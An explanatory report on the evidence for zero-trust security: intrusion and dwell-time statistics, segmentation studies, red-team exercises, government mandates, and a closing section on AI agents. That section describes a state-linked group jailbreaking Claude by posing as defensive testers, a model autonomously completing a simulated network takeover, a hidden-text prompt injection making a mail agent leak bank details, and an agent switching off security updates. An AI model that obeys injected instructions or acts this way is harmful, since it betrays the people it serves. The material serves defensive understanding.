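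The 0.5% won't stay fixed either, because each firm that joins makes the provider a better target. Storm-0558 seems to have understood this early. Google linked at least one entity connected with the group to Operation Aurora, the campaign that led Google to give up its privileged internal network. Investigators also tied it to the 2011 theft of secret keys from RSA, whose login devices tens of millions of people used. Sharing still reduces the average number of victims as long as the provider's yearly risk stays below 5%, but a provider that pauses its key replacements for two years raises its risk toward that limit.

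### Which attackers remain

Zero trust does move trust to other components, as sceptics say, but it also removes the advantage of being on the network, which the criminal with the bookkeeper's password relied on. It also hampers an intruder who controls one laptop or server and needs to reach others. If Cloudflare's account of its customer network is correct, even an attacker who arrives through a trusted supplier may be unable to reach some systems.

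Zero trust offers far less protection against someone who can forge the evidence or change the rules, such as a thief with a signing key, a dishonest administrator of the policy engine, or a state that has got into a supplier's build system. Protection against them depends on whoever holds the keys applying assume-breach to the control plane itself, and on logs that the intruder can't alter. An AI agent with administrative rights needs to be guarded in the same way.

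For the accountancy firm, renting a login service from a large provider is probably worthwhile. Its most likely attacker has a stolen password rather than a stolen signing key, and the provider can guard a key better than a firm of 150 accountants can. The State Department faces attackers who will target the provider to read the department's email, so it has good reason to pay for its own copy of the logs.

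## How often is a capable attacker already inside?

The State Department is far more likely than an accountancy firm to have an intruder on its network today, though both could buy the same zero-trust products. Nobody has measured that likelihood directly. An estimate has to combine researchers' counts of incidents per year with investigators' records of how long intruders stayed before being found, and each of the available samples leaves out something important.

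### Yearly intrusion rates

A typical firm had a 9.3% chance of at least one significant security incident in 2024, up from 2.5% in 2008, according to Cyentia Institute's *Information Risk Insights Study* (2025). Cyentia sells analysis of cyber risk, and CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, sponsored the study. The data come from Zywave, which serves insurers and has compiled more than 150,000 incidents from breach notices, company filings, lawsuits and freedom-of-information requests.

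The 9.3% figure is probably too high to use as an intrusion rate. Cyentia doesn't know how many firms exist, so it divides by the number already in the incident database, which leaves out firms that have never had a publicly known incident, and it calls the result an upper bound. The figure also includes lost equipment, system failures and data that staff exposed by accident, none of which requires an intruder. But it may miss some spying, because an intrusion in which a spy copies files and leaves no visible damage may never become public. The rise since 2008 is partly due to new disclosure laws, which made more firms report breaches.

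The *Cyber security breaches survey 2025/2026* (2026) samples firms instead of incidents, so it includes those with nothing to report. The polling company Ipsos questioned 2,112 businesses in late 2025 for Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) and the Home Office. It found that 43% had experienced a breach or attack in the previous 12 months. About half of those had seen only phishing, and 72% of the affected businesses that could specify an incident recovered from the worst one in "no time at all".

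By a stricter count, 19% of businesses were victims of a cyber crime. Most of these cases were also phishing that led to nothing further, but somebody had responded to the email or the sender had targeted that particular firm. Without phishing, the figure is 3%. Hacking, meaning unauthorised access or the takeover of an online account, affected 1%.

That 3% is a reasonable starting point for estimating serious intrusions, but it has gaps. If a criminal used a hijacked account to steal money, DSIT recorded the case as fraud. Fraud also affected 3% of businesses, and it is unknown how many businesses are in both groups. Firms can report only what they noticed, and DSIT suspects that small firms notice less because they monitor less. The figures for large firms are also unstable because Ipsos interviewed only 155 of them. Their rate of non-phishing crime fell from 15% to 6% in a year, but 6%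 of 155 is only about nine firms.

Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2026) covers far more cases, with over 22,000 confirmed breaches from roughly the year to autumn 2025. Verizon, which sells network and security services, collected them from almost a hundred contributors, including investigators, police forces and insurers. Readers can use the report to see what breaches have in common, but they can't work out a firm's yearly chance of one without knowing how many firms would have come to the contributors' attention if breached. Ransomware (malware that locks files until the victim pays) rose from 44% to 48% of the breaches in Verizon's data. In the British survey, the share of businesses reporting a ransomware attack fell from 3% to 1%. Both can be true, because ransomware can make up a larger share of breaches while the number of breaches per firm falls.

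The sources also differ on how attackers get in. Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* (2026) reports that software flaws overtook stolen credentials as the most common way in for the first time in the series' 19 years. Cyentia still puts stolen or misused accounts first, at 46% of the 2024 incidents for which it could identify a technique. The bookkeeper's stolen password is therefore still a realistic example, though it may no longer be typical.

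### Inside today, or inside some day

The other half of the estimate is dwell time. Mandiant, a part of Google that companies hire to investigate break-ins, found a median of 14 days in its 2025 cases (*M-Trends 2026 Report*, 2026).

Suppose that 1,000 firms each have a 10% yearly chance of an intrusion, and that every intruder stays for 14 days. The firms suffer 100 intrusions a year, or 1,400 days with an intruder inside. Dividing by 365 gives an average of 3.8 intruders at any moment, so about 0.4% of the firms have one today. The general formula is

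share of firms with an intruder today = intrusions per firm per year × mean dwell time in days / 365

The chance that a firm gets through ten years without an intrusion is 0.9 to the power of ten, or 35%. About 65% of the firms therefore suffer at least one.

"Assume breach" is false for more than 99 firms in 100 if it means that an attacker is inside now, but true for most firms if it means that an attacker will probably be inside at some point while the system is in use. Both results follow from the same 10%, and surveys could refute either claim, unlike the slogan about firms that don't yet know.

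The table repeats the calculation with the published rates. Its fourth column shows the result if every intruder stayed for 122 days, Mandiant's median for espionage cases.

| Group of firms | Yearly chance | Intruder inside today, 14-day stay | Intruder inside today, 122-day stay | At least one in ten years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illustration | 10% | 0.38% | 3.3% | 65% |
| Typical firm (Cyentia) | 9.3% | 0.36% | 3.1% | 62% |
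| All British businesses (DSIT) | 3% | 0.12% | 1.0% | 26% |
| Medium-sized British businesses (DSIT) | 4% | 0.15% | 1.3% | 34% |
| Large British businesses (DSIT) | 6% | 0.23% | 2.0% | 46% |

With 150 staff, the accountancy firm would count as medium-sized in Britain. On DSIT's figures, it is more likely than not to go ten years without noticing a serious intrusion, so even the weaker reading isn't a safe prediction for it. Whether the firm should buy containment could depend on which source it uses, because containment broke even at 5% in the earlier example, and DSIT's figure is 4% while Cyentia's is 9.3%.

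The right response depends on the reading. A security chief who believes an intruder is inside today should hunt for the intruder and revoke credentials. One who expects an intruder within ten years has a reason to divide up the network and limit what each account can open, because those decisions last for years. The one-day figure is the relevant one for the policy engine, which evaluates one request at a time.

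The ten-year column is probably too high, because it assumes that all firms in a group face the same risk and that each year is independent of the last. Suppose instead that a fifth of firms have a 42% yearly chance of an intrusion and the rest have 2%. The average is still 10% and the one-day share doesn't change, but only 35% of firms suffer an intrusion in ten years, because the same high-risk firms are hit repeatedly. DSIT did find repeat victims among businesses with a non-phishing cyber crime, which averaged two such crimes in the year, although half had only one.

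### Why a median of 14 days misleads

SecurityWeek's *M-Trends 2026* (2026) reports that Mandiant's median dwell time fell from 146 days in 2015 to 10 in 2023, then rose to 11 in 2024 and 14 in 2025. Better detection probably explains some of the overall fall, but criminals who want a ransom also have to announce themselves, which ends the dwell time without any skill on the defender's part. The attackers told the victim in 44% of Mandiant's ransomware cases. Across all its cases, the victim's own staff were the first to find evidence 52% of the time, and an outside organisation or the attacker told the victim in the rest.

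The formula requires the mean because every extra day an intruder stays adds a day of exposure, and the median ignores how long the longest stays last. If nine of ten intrusions lasted 14 days and one lasted 393, the median would be 14 days and the mean about 52. With a 10% yearly chance of intrusion, 1.4% of firms would have an intruder inside today, almost four times the first estimate.

The 393-day figure is the real average from Mandiant's cases involving BRICKSTORM, a hidden program that lets an attacker back into a network. Attackers install it on equipment such as VPN gateways, which usually can't run the software that detects intruders on laptops and servers. Mandiant does not give a mean for all its cases, so the one-in-ten mixture is invented.

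In this mixture, the one long intrusion accounts for 393 of the 519 days with an intruder inside. If someone searched all the firms on a random day, about three in four of the intruders they found would therefore be patient ones who know how to stay hidden, although only one intrusion in ten is of that kind. This is the best statistical argument for designing against a capable attacker.

Even the mean covers only intrusions that came to light and that the victim hired Mandiant to investigate. The sample is Mandiant's own investigations of targeted attacks in 2025, which total more than 500,000 hours of work. It leaves out firms that clean up a minor infection themselves, firms that can't afford Mandiant, and firms that never notice an intrusion.

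Intruders who are never detected could easily outnumber all the others at any given time. Suppose that for every ten detected intrusions in the example, one more lasts five years and is never detected. Among 1,000 firms with 100 detected intrusions a year, that adds ten undetected ones a year. The share of firms with an intruder inside today would rise from 1.4% to 6.4%, and almost four-fifths of those intruders would never be detected. Nobody knows whether the true proportion of undetected intrusions is one in eleven or one in a thousand.

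Deleting old logs can also hide the beginning of an intrusion that is later discovered. Kutscher (2026), in *M-Trends 2026*, notes that many organisations keep logs for only 90 days, so they can't find out how an intruder who stayed for nearly 400 days got in. Investigators who have to date the entry from the oldest surviving evidence may underestimate how long the intruder stayed. Kutscher runs Mandiant's consulting business and recommends keeping logs longer alongside an invitation to use the company's services, but whatever his motives, 90 days of logs can't cover an intrusion that lasted nearly 400.

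### Different targets, different answers

Large companies have more to steal and more ways in, and they face a higher chance of an incident. Cyentia estimates that firms with under $10 million in yearly revenue have 0.6 times the median chance, and those with over $100 billion about 3.5 times. An earlier edition of its report, covered by Claims Journal (2020), put the yearly chance of a breach at about 50% for the 250 largest American firms and 2% for small and mid-sized ones. The gap has since narrowed. Cyentia finds that the chance has more than doubled for firms with under $100 million in revenue and has fallen for the very largest, though the report gives the fall as half in one passage and a third in another.

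The kind of attacker also varies by industry. In Verizon's cases, espionage was a motive in 21% of breaches in education and 15% in manufacturing, but only 3% in finance and 2% in healthcare. A manufacturer therefore has more reason to expect an attacker who will wait than a hospital does, since a hospital should expect a thief who wants money soon. In another group of Mandiant's cases, North Koreans got themselves hired as remote IT workers. Their median dwell time was also 122 days, and they had valid accounts from their first day.

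An average can be badly misleading, as it is for utilities. Cyentia estimates that a utility has a 4.5% chance of an incident each year, one of the lowest rates it reports for any sector. If intruders stayed for 14 days, fewer than two utilities in a thousand would have one inside today. Yet some American utilities were targets of Volt Typhoon, a Chinese state group that used real accounts and tools already installed on its victims' machines, which left little for security software to detect. In February 2024, US agencies disclosed that the group had broken into organisations in communications, energy, transport and water, and had kept access to some of them for at least five years. The agencies concluded that it was preparing to disrupt these services in a crisis, which would explain why it had kept quiet for so long.

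If each utility had a 1% yearly chance of such an intrusion, and each intrusion lasted five years, 5% of utilities would have an intruder inside on any given day. That is 13 times the share for a 10% yearly chance and a 14-day stay. The 1% is invented, because no public count gives the number of victims as a share of the utilities at risk. But a security chief at a power company can reasonably believe that an attacker may be inside now, while the accountancy firm has much weaker grounds for believing this.

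Even a small firm can't assume that an unskilled intruder won't be followed by a more capable one. Some criminals specialise in getting in, often with fake browser updates or malicious advertisements, and then hand the access to a more dangerous group. In Mandiant's cases, the median time between entry and hand-off fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025. SecurityWeek reports that the hand-off is often automatic, because the first group's malware installs the second group's tools directly. An earlier compromise was the way in for 30% of Mandiant's ransomware cases, twice the share in 2024.

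### Whether AI has made capable attackers more common

Many attackers were using AI by 2025, mostly for things attackers already knew how to do. Verizon found that the median attacker in its AI data had sought help with 15 documented techniques, and some had sought help with 40 or 50. When AI helped write malware, dozens of existing programs could usually do the same job. Less than 2.5% of those cases involved a technique with one known example or none.

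Mandiant investigated one theft in which malware used an AI tool already installed on the victim's computer to search for passwords and keys. But it concluded that AI did not directly cause the breaches of 2025 and that the vast majority of successful intrusions still came from ordinary human and organisational failures.

This is only partly reassuring, because moving through a badly divided network doesn't require new techniques. Software that helps a beginner use the old ones can make that beginner a capable attacker. Both sets of figures also end in 2025, and Verizon reports early signs in 2026 that AI is speeding up the discovery and use of software flaws. Attackers were already exploiting flaws an average of seven days before a patch was available, according to Mandiant's latest estimate.

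The clearest public case of AI doing most of an intruder's work was reported in November 2025 by Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. A group that Anthropic believed to be sponsored by the Chinese state had used Claude to attack about 30 organisations. The operators broke the attack into innocent-looking tasks and told the model that it was doing defensive testing. Anthropic estimated that Claude carried out 80% to 90% of the work, including finding flaws, collecting credentials and sorting stolen data, while people made a few key decisions. The attackers broke into only a small number of the targets. Claude also reported finding credentials that didn't work, so people had to check its results.

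Anthropic did not name the victims, so outsiders can't easily verify its account. If the account is accurate, the campaign shows that a state group could use AI to attack more organisations with the same number of people. The campaign is weaker evidence that AI lets an unskilled person do what a state group does, because this group had its own experienced operators.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, built a simulated company network to test what a model can do without an experienced operator. A complete attack on the network takes 32 steps, from first exploration to full takeover. In April 2026 the Institute reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the attack, which it did in three of ten attempts. The model completed 22 steps on average, and newer models may do better.

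The test network had no defenders trying to stop the model and no penalty for setting off alarms, and its designers had made sure that a route to the end existed. In a real company, an intruder that tried dozens of noisy approaches might lose its access after the second one, and a well-divided network might have no complete route. The result therefore applies better to a small, poorly monitored company than to the State Department. The test also measured ability, and how often attackers use that ability depends on who can get hold of such a model and whether its developer notices.

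If AI does make attacks more common, it may weaken one reading of assume-breach, that an intruder is inside now, and strengthen the other, that one will get in eventually. For example, if automated attackers doubled the yearly chance of intrusion from 10% to 20% but finished in two days instead of 14, the share of firms with an intruder inside today would fall from 0.4% to 0.1%. The share with at least one intrusion in ten years would rise from 65% to 89%. Searching for hidden intruders would then be less useful, and barriers that work before anyone notices an attack would matter more.

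### Data that would settle the point

The available evidence lacks a search of firms that have no reason to think anyone has broken in. For such a study, independent investigators would choose 1,000 of these firms at random, examine each one thoroughly and publish the results by firm size and sector. They would also need to plant harmless test intruders in some of the networks to estimate how many real intruders the search had missed.

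Searching a thousand firms would be enough to distinguish the main possibilities. If the search finds four out of five intruders and 0.4% of firms have one, investigators should find about three. If 3% of firms have one, they should find about 24. Water companies and banks would need separate searches, because the sample would include too few of either to be informative. Few firms would volunteer, and those that did might be unusually well defended, so a government would probably have to require the searches or pay for them.

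Insurers could supply a cheaper but less complete answer. They know both how many firms they cover and how many of those make a claim, a comparison missing from Verizon's collection. In Britain, 47% of businesses have some form of insurance against cyber risks. Cyentia has asked for data from insurance claims and from investigators for its next edition. Claims would give a better yearly rate for crimes that victims notice, such as ransomware, but firms can't claim for break-ins they haven't noticed, so the data would reveal little about intruders like Volt Typhoon.

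## What the evidence says about damage prevented and cost

A firm deciding whether to buy zero trust needs to know how much damage it would prevent, as well as the yearly chance of an intrusion. The containment example assumed that spending $300,000 would cut the loss from an intrusion by 60%. If the true reduction were 5%, the programme would be a poor purchase. Researchers have tried to estimate the reduction by modelling networks on a computer, questioning the people who run them and attacking live networks. Attacks on live networks provide the best evidence, but researchers have carried out few of them.

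### Two networks with a red team inside

In early 2023 CISA's red team attacked a civilian federal agency without warning its defenders, using a method called SILENTSHIELD (CISA, 2024). The team imitates a foreign state's hackers for months, partly to measure dwell time, and then helps the agency's staff fix the weaknesses.

The team first got in through an unpatched web server, which gave it control of a group of machines running the Solaris operating system, but it had no credentials that would let it move from there to the agency's Windows network. It then entered the Windows network by phishing, found unsecured administrator credentials, and took over the whole network. It also crossed into a partner organisation that had a trusted connection to the agency. Nobody noticed for five months, until CISA told the agency, according to Publicnow (2024).

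So the same team got through one part of the agency using unsecured credentials, but was stopped in another because it had none. That supports least privilege and careful password storage, neither of which requires buying a policy engine. Security Intelligence's *New cybersecurity advisory highlights defense-in-depth strategies* (2024) reports that the agency also failed to respond effectively and lacked the controls to log the attack.

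CISA's *Enhancing Cyber Resilience* (2024) describes a second exercise, requested by a critical infrastructure organisation. The team got in through a web shell, a hidden program for controlling a server remotely, which another company had left behind after an earlier security test. CISA reports that the team then compromised a domain controller, the server that manages accounts on a Windows network, and a dashboard for industrial equipment. The defenders saw early signs of the attack but didn't act on them promptly. CISA concluded that the organisation had relied too heavily on software that monitors individual machines and had too little protection on the network between them.

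Both exercises used real networks and skilled attackers, which makes them better evidence than any model. But they cover only two organisations, and CISA didn't attack either one both before and after a move to zero trust. The exercises show how far a team can get when internal barriers are weak, but not how far it would have got against good ones.

### Fewer routes, but a short one remains

Basta, Ikram and colleagues (2021), in *Towards a Zero-Trust Micro-segmentation Network Security Strategy*, tried to measure the effect of micro-segmentation, which puts barriers within a network. They found only one earlier attempt to quantify its overall effect, a study that measured how long an attacker took to cross a simulated network.

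The study used data from a university with 300 machines and a care organisation with 238. The university data included a scan for known software flaws, which was used to draw an attack graph, a map of every series of steps an intruder could take to reach a goal. The study then compared a flat version of the network with a segmented one. Nobody attacked either network, so the results describe opportunities for attack rather than incidents.

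| University network | Flat | Segmented |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs of machines allowed to connect | 90,000 | 4,045 |
| Shortest attack paths between all starting points and goals | 1,633,440 | 3,455 |
| Average length of those paths, in steps | 5 | 10 |
| Length of the very shortest path | 2 | 2 |
| Number of paths that short | 359 | 265 |

Basta and colleagues summarise their results as an improvement of 60% to 90%, and the number of attack paths fell by more than 99%. However, an intruder needs only one path, and 265 of the remaining paths were as short as the shortest one before segmentation. Segmentation also made software flaws harder to reach without repairing them. When the researchers combined the paths with the severity of those flaws, the modelled probability of compromise fell by an average of only 20%, and for one machine it fell from 0.8 to 0.64.

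An intruder who could take over one machine after another could still move between 94% of pairs of machines in the segmented university network and 73% in the care organisation. The directory and backup servers kept many of their connections because so many other machines depend on them. The intruder at the accountancy firm used a backup account to read every server. These results suggest that segmentation alone might not have prevented that.

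For the flat network in their comparison, Basta and colleagues assumed that every machine could connect to every other through any of 65,535 ports, which exaggerates the improvement if the real network already had some barriers. One of the four researchers also worked for ditno, a company that sells micro-segmentation. On the other hand, the model leaves out defenders, who have more chances to notice an intruder taking ten steps than one taking five. The 20% figure could therefore be too low for an organisation that monitors its network well.

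Neither number measures money lost, but using one rather than the other to estimate savings can change a budget decision. In the containment example, a programme that cut losses by 99% would be worth paying $300,000 a year for if the yearly chance of an intrusion were above about 3%. If it cut losses by 20%, the chance would have to be above 15%. Cyentia's upper estimate for a typical firm is 9.3%, so a manager would buy the programme if they measured savings by the path count, but not if they used the risk score.

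An earlier modelling study, *Enterprise Cyber Resiliency Against Lateral Movement* (2019), found that the choice of barriers can matter more than their number. It divides access by giving a user different accounts for different machines, so that one stolen account opens fewer of them. Dividing 15% of the links between users and machines, starting with the most connected machines, reduced an intruder's reach to nearly a third of the original. Starting with the most connected users worked less well.

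The drawback was extra accounts, which users might be reluctant to manage. Single sign-on might not help, because it could reconnect the accounts for an intruder as well as for the employee. An organisation that wants the security benefit may have to accept some of the daily effort that Herley counted.

### What 138 practitioners reported

Aiello's doctoral dissertation at Dakota State University, *Prescriptive Zero Trust* (2024), relied on the opinions and recollections of people who use zero trust. Aiello surveyed 138 security professionals online, 78% of them in North America. Sixty-one (44%) said their organisation had found unauthorised access to its systems or data in the previous 12 months.

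The respondents ranked 55 security measures, in 11 groups of five, by importance. Aiello compared the rankings from organisations that had found unauthorised access with those from the other 77. No measure's ranking correlated strongly with breaches. Micro-segmentation had a correlation of 0.13, on a scale from −1 to 1 where 0 means no correlation, so respondents from breached organisations considered it slightly less important than the others did.

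Such a comparison can't show whether a measure works, because a firm can rank micro-segmentation first without having any. Aiello also suggests that a measure is effective if breached organisations ranked it higher than the others did, as they did with software that stops sensitive data from leaving. But they may have started to value the software only after the breach, or they may already have had it when the breach happened and it didn't stop the intruder.

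One comparison does use actual adoption. Of the 72 organisations with a tool that checks their cloud settings for mistakes, 40% had found unauthorised access, compared with 48% of the 66 without one. With so few organisations, the gap could easily be chance, and the figures are compatible with a rate anywhere from about 25 percentage points lower to eight points higher among those with the tool. Aiello couldn't have made a useful comparison for second proofs of identity, because 136 of the 138 respondents had switched them on.

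The dissertation also reports that no organisation at its two highest levels of security had identified a breach. However, Aiello set the boundaries between the levels from the average rankings of the 55 measures, not by inspecting each organisation, so the result doesn't show what happens to firms that reach the top level.

Aiello acknowledges that the survey had no comparison group and that nobody verified the answers. The survey also excluded people with no experience of zero trust, so their employers' breaches don't appear. Only 1% of British businesses told DSIT that they had been hacked. The 44% is more likely to be higher because organisations with zero-trust specialists are bigger targets and look harder for intruders, than because zero trust attracts intruders.

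### Why adopters may look safer than they are

The bias can also favour zero trust, because well-run firms are more likely to adopt it and would suffer fewer breaches anyway. In a hypothetical group of 1,000 firms, zero trust has no effect at all. Half the firms are well run and each have a 4% yearly chance of a breach, while the other half are badly run and each have a 12% chance. Among the well-run firms, 80% use zero trust, compared with 20% of the badly run ones.

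On average, the 500 adopters would have 28 breaches a year and the other 500 firms would have 52. A survey would show that adopters had 46% fewer breaches, even though zero trust had prevented none, because the kind of firm that adopts it would have had fewer breaches anyway.

A researcher could correct for this by comparing well-run firms only with each other, but would first have to measure how well each firm is run. Zero-trust programmes themselves produce some of the obvious signs, such as an accurate list of devices and prompt software updates, so correcting for these could hide some of the programmes' real effect. Also, if a firm adopts zero trust because of a bad breach, a survey covering the whole year will count that breach against the programme, even though the breach came first.

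### Reviews, simulations and savings claims

Gathering more papers doesn't help much in estimating the harm prevented if few of them measure it. Gambo and Almulhem (2025), in *Zero Trust Architecture: A Systematic Literature Review*, narrowed 1,774 search results to 91 articles from the previous ten years. They asked where organisations apply zero trust, what difficulties they face and which technologies contribute to it, but not how much harm it prevents. They also excluded technical reports, which would rule out red-team findings like CISA's.

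The healthcare papers in the review illustrate the kind of evidence available. In one, researchers compared zero trust with perimeter defence at an American healthcare company of about 50,000 people. They judged zero trust more secure but found that it added costs and support work, and they recommended a mixture of the two. Their conclusion is an informed opinion about one company. In another paper, researchers proposed a five-stage plan for small and medium-sized healthcare organisations and tested it in Cisco's network simulator, but warned that real networks might perform differently. A third paper used four simulated scenarios to demonstrate a trust score.

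*A Bayesian Network-Driven Zero Trust Model for Cyber Risk Quantification* (Abdelmagid, Ezell and McShane, 2026) simulates zero trust in small and medium-sized firms using two linked Bayesian networks, which are diagrams of events joined by probabilities. The first estimates the chance that a firm will successfully adopt zero trust, given obstacles such as a small budget and old systems. The second estimates how well zero trust tools would then deal with common attacks.

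Keeping these two questions apart is useful. In an invented example, if a firm has a 60% chance of getting the system to work, and a working system would halve its losses, it should expect to save 30%, not 50%. But the simulation can only combine the probabilities that researchers give it. Abdelmagid and colleagues draw on data about real attacks, which can show which attacks are common but not what would have happened to the same firm with a different design.

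Savings figures paid for by sellers are even weaker evidence. Aiello writes that adopters report "huge improvements" in security, citing a 2021 study that Microsoft commissioned from Forrester about Microsoft's own products. Forrester interviewed customers, combined them into one hypothetical company and calculated a 92% return over three years. A calculation like this leaves out firms that considered the products and chose something cheaper, and it can only estimate the savings from breaches that never happened.

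### What organisations pay

The costs aren't well documented either. Abdelmagid and colleagues report that firms have no standard framework for estimating them. After the initial purchases and training, a firm has to keep paying people to maintain the rules and monitor activity, though it may save some money on VPNs and overlapping software licences. Abdelmagid and colleagues also cite research in which nearly half of adopters called integrating old systems the greatest threat to success.

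Some firms hesitate or adopt only part of the design because they are unsure of the return. Stopping halfway can be the worst outcome, because the firm has already paid the fixed costs and may still have a flat network behind its new gateway. Tom Vazdar, the security professor quoted by ITPro, warns that staff who face too many checks find ways around them. These workarounds save staff time, so they would appear as a benefit in Herley's calculation even though they weaken the protection.

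Federal awards give a rough idea of what zero trust costs. In September 2021 the Technology Modernization Fund, which finances government computing projects, made awards for zero-trust work of about $30 million to the General Services Administration, $20 million to the Department of Education and about $10 million to the Office of Personnel Management. The awards funded particular projects and don't represent the full cost, since agencies also use their own staff and budgets.

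Companies are adopting zero trust even though its returns are uncertain. In a 2024 Gartner survey, more than half of companies worldwide had at least partly adopted a zero-trust strategy, though a company could count as a partial adopter after protecting very little. Gambo and Almulhem also cite a forecast that the market will grow from $32 billion in 2023 to $133 billion by 2032, or about 17% a year. This spending forecast isn't evidence of effectiveness, because a product can sell well before anyone has measured how much harm it prevents.

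### What the US government requires

Some organisations don't get to weigh the cost against the benefit. Executive Order 14028, which President Biden signed in May 2021 after the SolarWinds intrusion, gave the head of every federal agency 60 days to produce a plan for adopting zero trust. The plan had to draw on NIST's migration steps, include a schedule and identify the work that would improve security soonest.

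In January 2022 the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which oversees agencies' budgets and management, set specific goals in memorandum M-22-09. Civilian agencies had until the end of September 2024 to meet them. As issued, the memorandum told every agency to do the following, among other things:

- Require staff to log in with a second proof of identity that a fake website can't capture, such as a security key.
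- Keep a complete inventory of devices, and consider at least one fact about the device as well as the user's identity when deciding on access.
- Encrypt web traffic inside the agency's own network.
- Choose an internal application of moderate sensitivity and make it safe to use over the internet without a VPN.
- Stop requiring special characters in passwords and regular password changes.

The last item is unusual because the government removed two security measures that took up staff time every year. Herley had argued that experts have reasons to add measures and none to remove them. A security key may also take less effort than the codes and password changes it replaces. If so, the requirement would pass Herley's test even at an agency that few attackers care about.

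Many of these requirements don't vary with the value of what they protect. A clerk who orders stationery needs the same kind of login as one who handles witness records. That can still be proportionate, because an intruder could start from either clerk's stolen account. But the memorandum lets each agency plan its own approach to isolating applications, which can cost far more. Agencies are also expected to sort their data by sensitivity.

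The Defense Department has a longer list. Its 2022 strategy set out 152 activities and required the department's components to complete 91 of them, the "target level", by the end of fiscal year 2027 (September 2027). The NSA's guidelines of January 2026 arrange all 152 into five phases. According to ITPro, a discovery phase comes first, then a phase of 36 activities, then one of 41 that brings an organisation to the target level. The NSA had not yet published the two advanced phases when ITPro's article appeared.

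The strategy sets the deadline for the department's own components, so ITPro seems to go too far in calling the target mandatory for American organisations in critical sectors. A private water company can use the guidelines without having to meet the deadline.

The Defense Department's minimum is closer to the uniform treatment that critics object to, because every component has to reach the target level whatever data it holds. The other 61 activities allow stricter protection where the department needs it. Counting activities is also an incomplete measure of progress. An auditor can confirm that a component has completed all 91 target-level activities without learning whether they would limit how far a red team gets, so progress reports also need to include the results of red-team attacks.

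NIST's practical guide to zero trust, published in June 2025, draws on the work of 24 collaborators, including Microsoft, Okta and Zscaler, all of which sell zero trust products. Its example systems show that products from different companies can work together, which is useful to a buyer but isn't evidence of fewer or smaller losses. NIST tells organisations to assess the threat, their vulnerabilities, the likelihood of a compromise and its impact before they adopt anything in the guide. A private firm can decide against zero trust after that assessment, but a civilian agency covered by the OMB memorandum must still meet the memorandum's goals, though it could use the assessment to decide where to start.

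### A trial that would settle the effect

The federal deadlines also made zero trust harder to evaluate, because OMB gave every civilian agency the same date and left no similar group still waiting to start. If OMB had chosen at random which agencies went first, researchers could have compared early adopters with late ones without worrying that the early ones were better run. A state government or a large hospital group could still introduce zero trust this way.

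A trial that measured real breaches would have to be very large. Suppose 3% of firms normally suffer a serious breach each year, as in DSIT's survey, and researchers want an 80% chance of detecting a real effect by the usual statistical standard. If zero trust halves the number of breaches, they would need about 1,500 firms in each group for a year. If it reduces them by a fifth, as much as modelled risk fell at the university, they would need more than 11,000 in each. Researchers could still miss the main benefit, because zero trust is supposed to make breaches smaller as well as rarer.

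Simulated attacks would make the trial manageable, because every organisation would produce a result. A red team could start each attack with an ordinary employee's laptop and password, and have two weeks to reach a file of dummy records. If it succeeded at 80% of the organisations still waiting for zero trust and 50% of those that had it, 36 organisations in each group would be enough to detect the difference. The researchers should also record how many systems the team reached, how long it went undetected, what the programme cost and how much time staff lost to extra checks.

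That would measure only how far an intruder could get. To estimate the money saved, researchers would have to combine the results with each firm's yearly chance of an intrusion and insurers' records of what similar breaches cost. They should also run a second round in which the team starts with an administrator's account on the login service, because testing only the easier case would make zero trust look better than it is.

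## Treating AI agents as components that will be hijacked or misbehave

A red team needs a stolen password or laptop to start an attack on an office network, but it may only need to send an email to attack an AI agent. An AI agent is a system built on an AI model that plans and acts through software tools with little human intervention. Many agents read their owners' email and may follow instructions they find in it. In prompt injection, an attacker plants instructions in material an AI model reads so that the model will follow them.

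### Valid credentials and a stranger's instructions

Suppose the bookkeeper at the accountancy firm has an agent that can search her mailbox and send email in her name. She asks it to use her recent correspondence to answer a message that appears to be from a supplier but is from a criminal. The criminal asks for an invoice number and, below that, in white text on a white background, tells the agent to find the clients' bank details and forward them to another address. The agent replies with the invoice number and forwards the bank details.

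A policy engine would probably allow these actions, because the agent has valid credentials, runs on a known machine, and has a job that includes reading this mailbox and sending email. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) says that a valid credential may open a system without establishing which actions are authorised. OpenAI wants security teams to verify on whose behalf an agent is acting, which in this case changed halfway through the job.

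Security engineers call a program a "confused deputy" when someone who lacks its privileges gets the program to use them on their behalf. Programmers can usually fix this problem in ordinary software. In December 2025, David C, a technical director at Britain's NCSC, argued in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* that they can't fix it in a language model.

David C compares prompt injection with SQL injection, in which an attacker types database commands into a web form. Developers prevent SQL injection by sending the command and the visitor's text to the database separately, so the database can't mistake one for the other. A language model has no such separation, because it predicts the next token (a word or part of one) from all the text so far, whoever wrote it. He therefore calls the model an "inherently confusable deputy" and thinks there is a good chance that nobody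 will ever fully prevent prompt injection. He advises developers to limit what a hijacked model can do, using ordinary software that doesn't depend on the model's judgement. If the remaining risk is too high, they may need to do the job without a language model.

NIST foresaw part of this problem in 2020, two years before anyone coined the term "prompt injection". In section 5.7 of *Zero Trust Architecture*, Rose and colleagues considered software agents that manage security and deal with the policy engine in place of a human administrator. They warned that an attacker who could interact with such an agent might trick it into granting access or doing a task for the attacker. An agent might also face weaker login checks, needing only a secret key where a person would need a second proof of identity. They thought the biggest risk was an agent's own errors, such as mistaking an attack for normal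 activity. They suggested regular retuning to reduce these errors, but had no specific remedy for attackers tricking an agent.

### What six agencies advise

In May 2026 six agencies from five countries published joint advice, the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*. The other five were CISA and the NSA from the United States, and the national cyber security centres of Canada, New Zealand and the UK. They sort the risks into five kinds:

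- Privilege risks arise when an agent has more access than its task needs, or when an attacker steals its keys and impersonates it.
- Design and configuration risks include checking an agent's permissions once, at start-up, and relying on the answer from then on.
- Behaviour risks are actions that nobody intended, with or without an attacker. An agent told to keep a system running as much as possible might switch off security updates to avoid restarts.
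- Structural risks come from the connections between agents, tools and data. If one agent makes up an answer, the next may treat it as fact.
- Accountability risks arise because long chains of delegation and enormous logs make it hard to find out which component caused an error.

Their main example of a privilege risk is an agent that approves purchases and writes to suppliers:

1. To avoid delays, the organisation gives the agent broad access to its financial systems, email and contracts. It reviews these permissions only when it first installs the agent.
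2. Other agents come to rely on the purchasing agent's output and trust its actions.
3. An attacker takes over a minor tool that the agent uses, and through it gains the agent's privileges.
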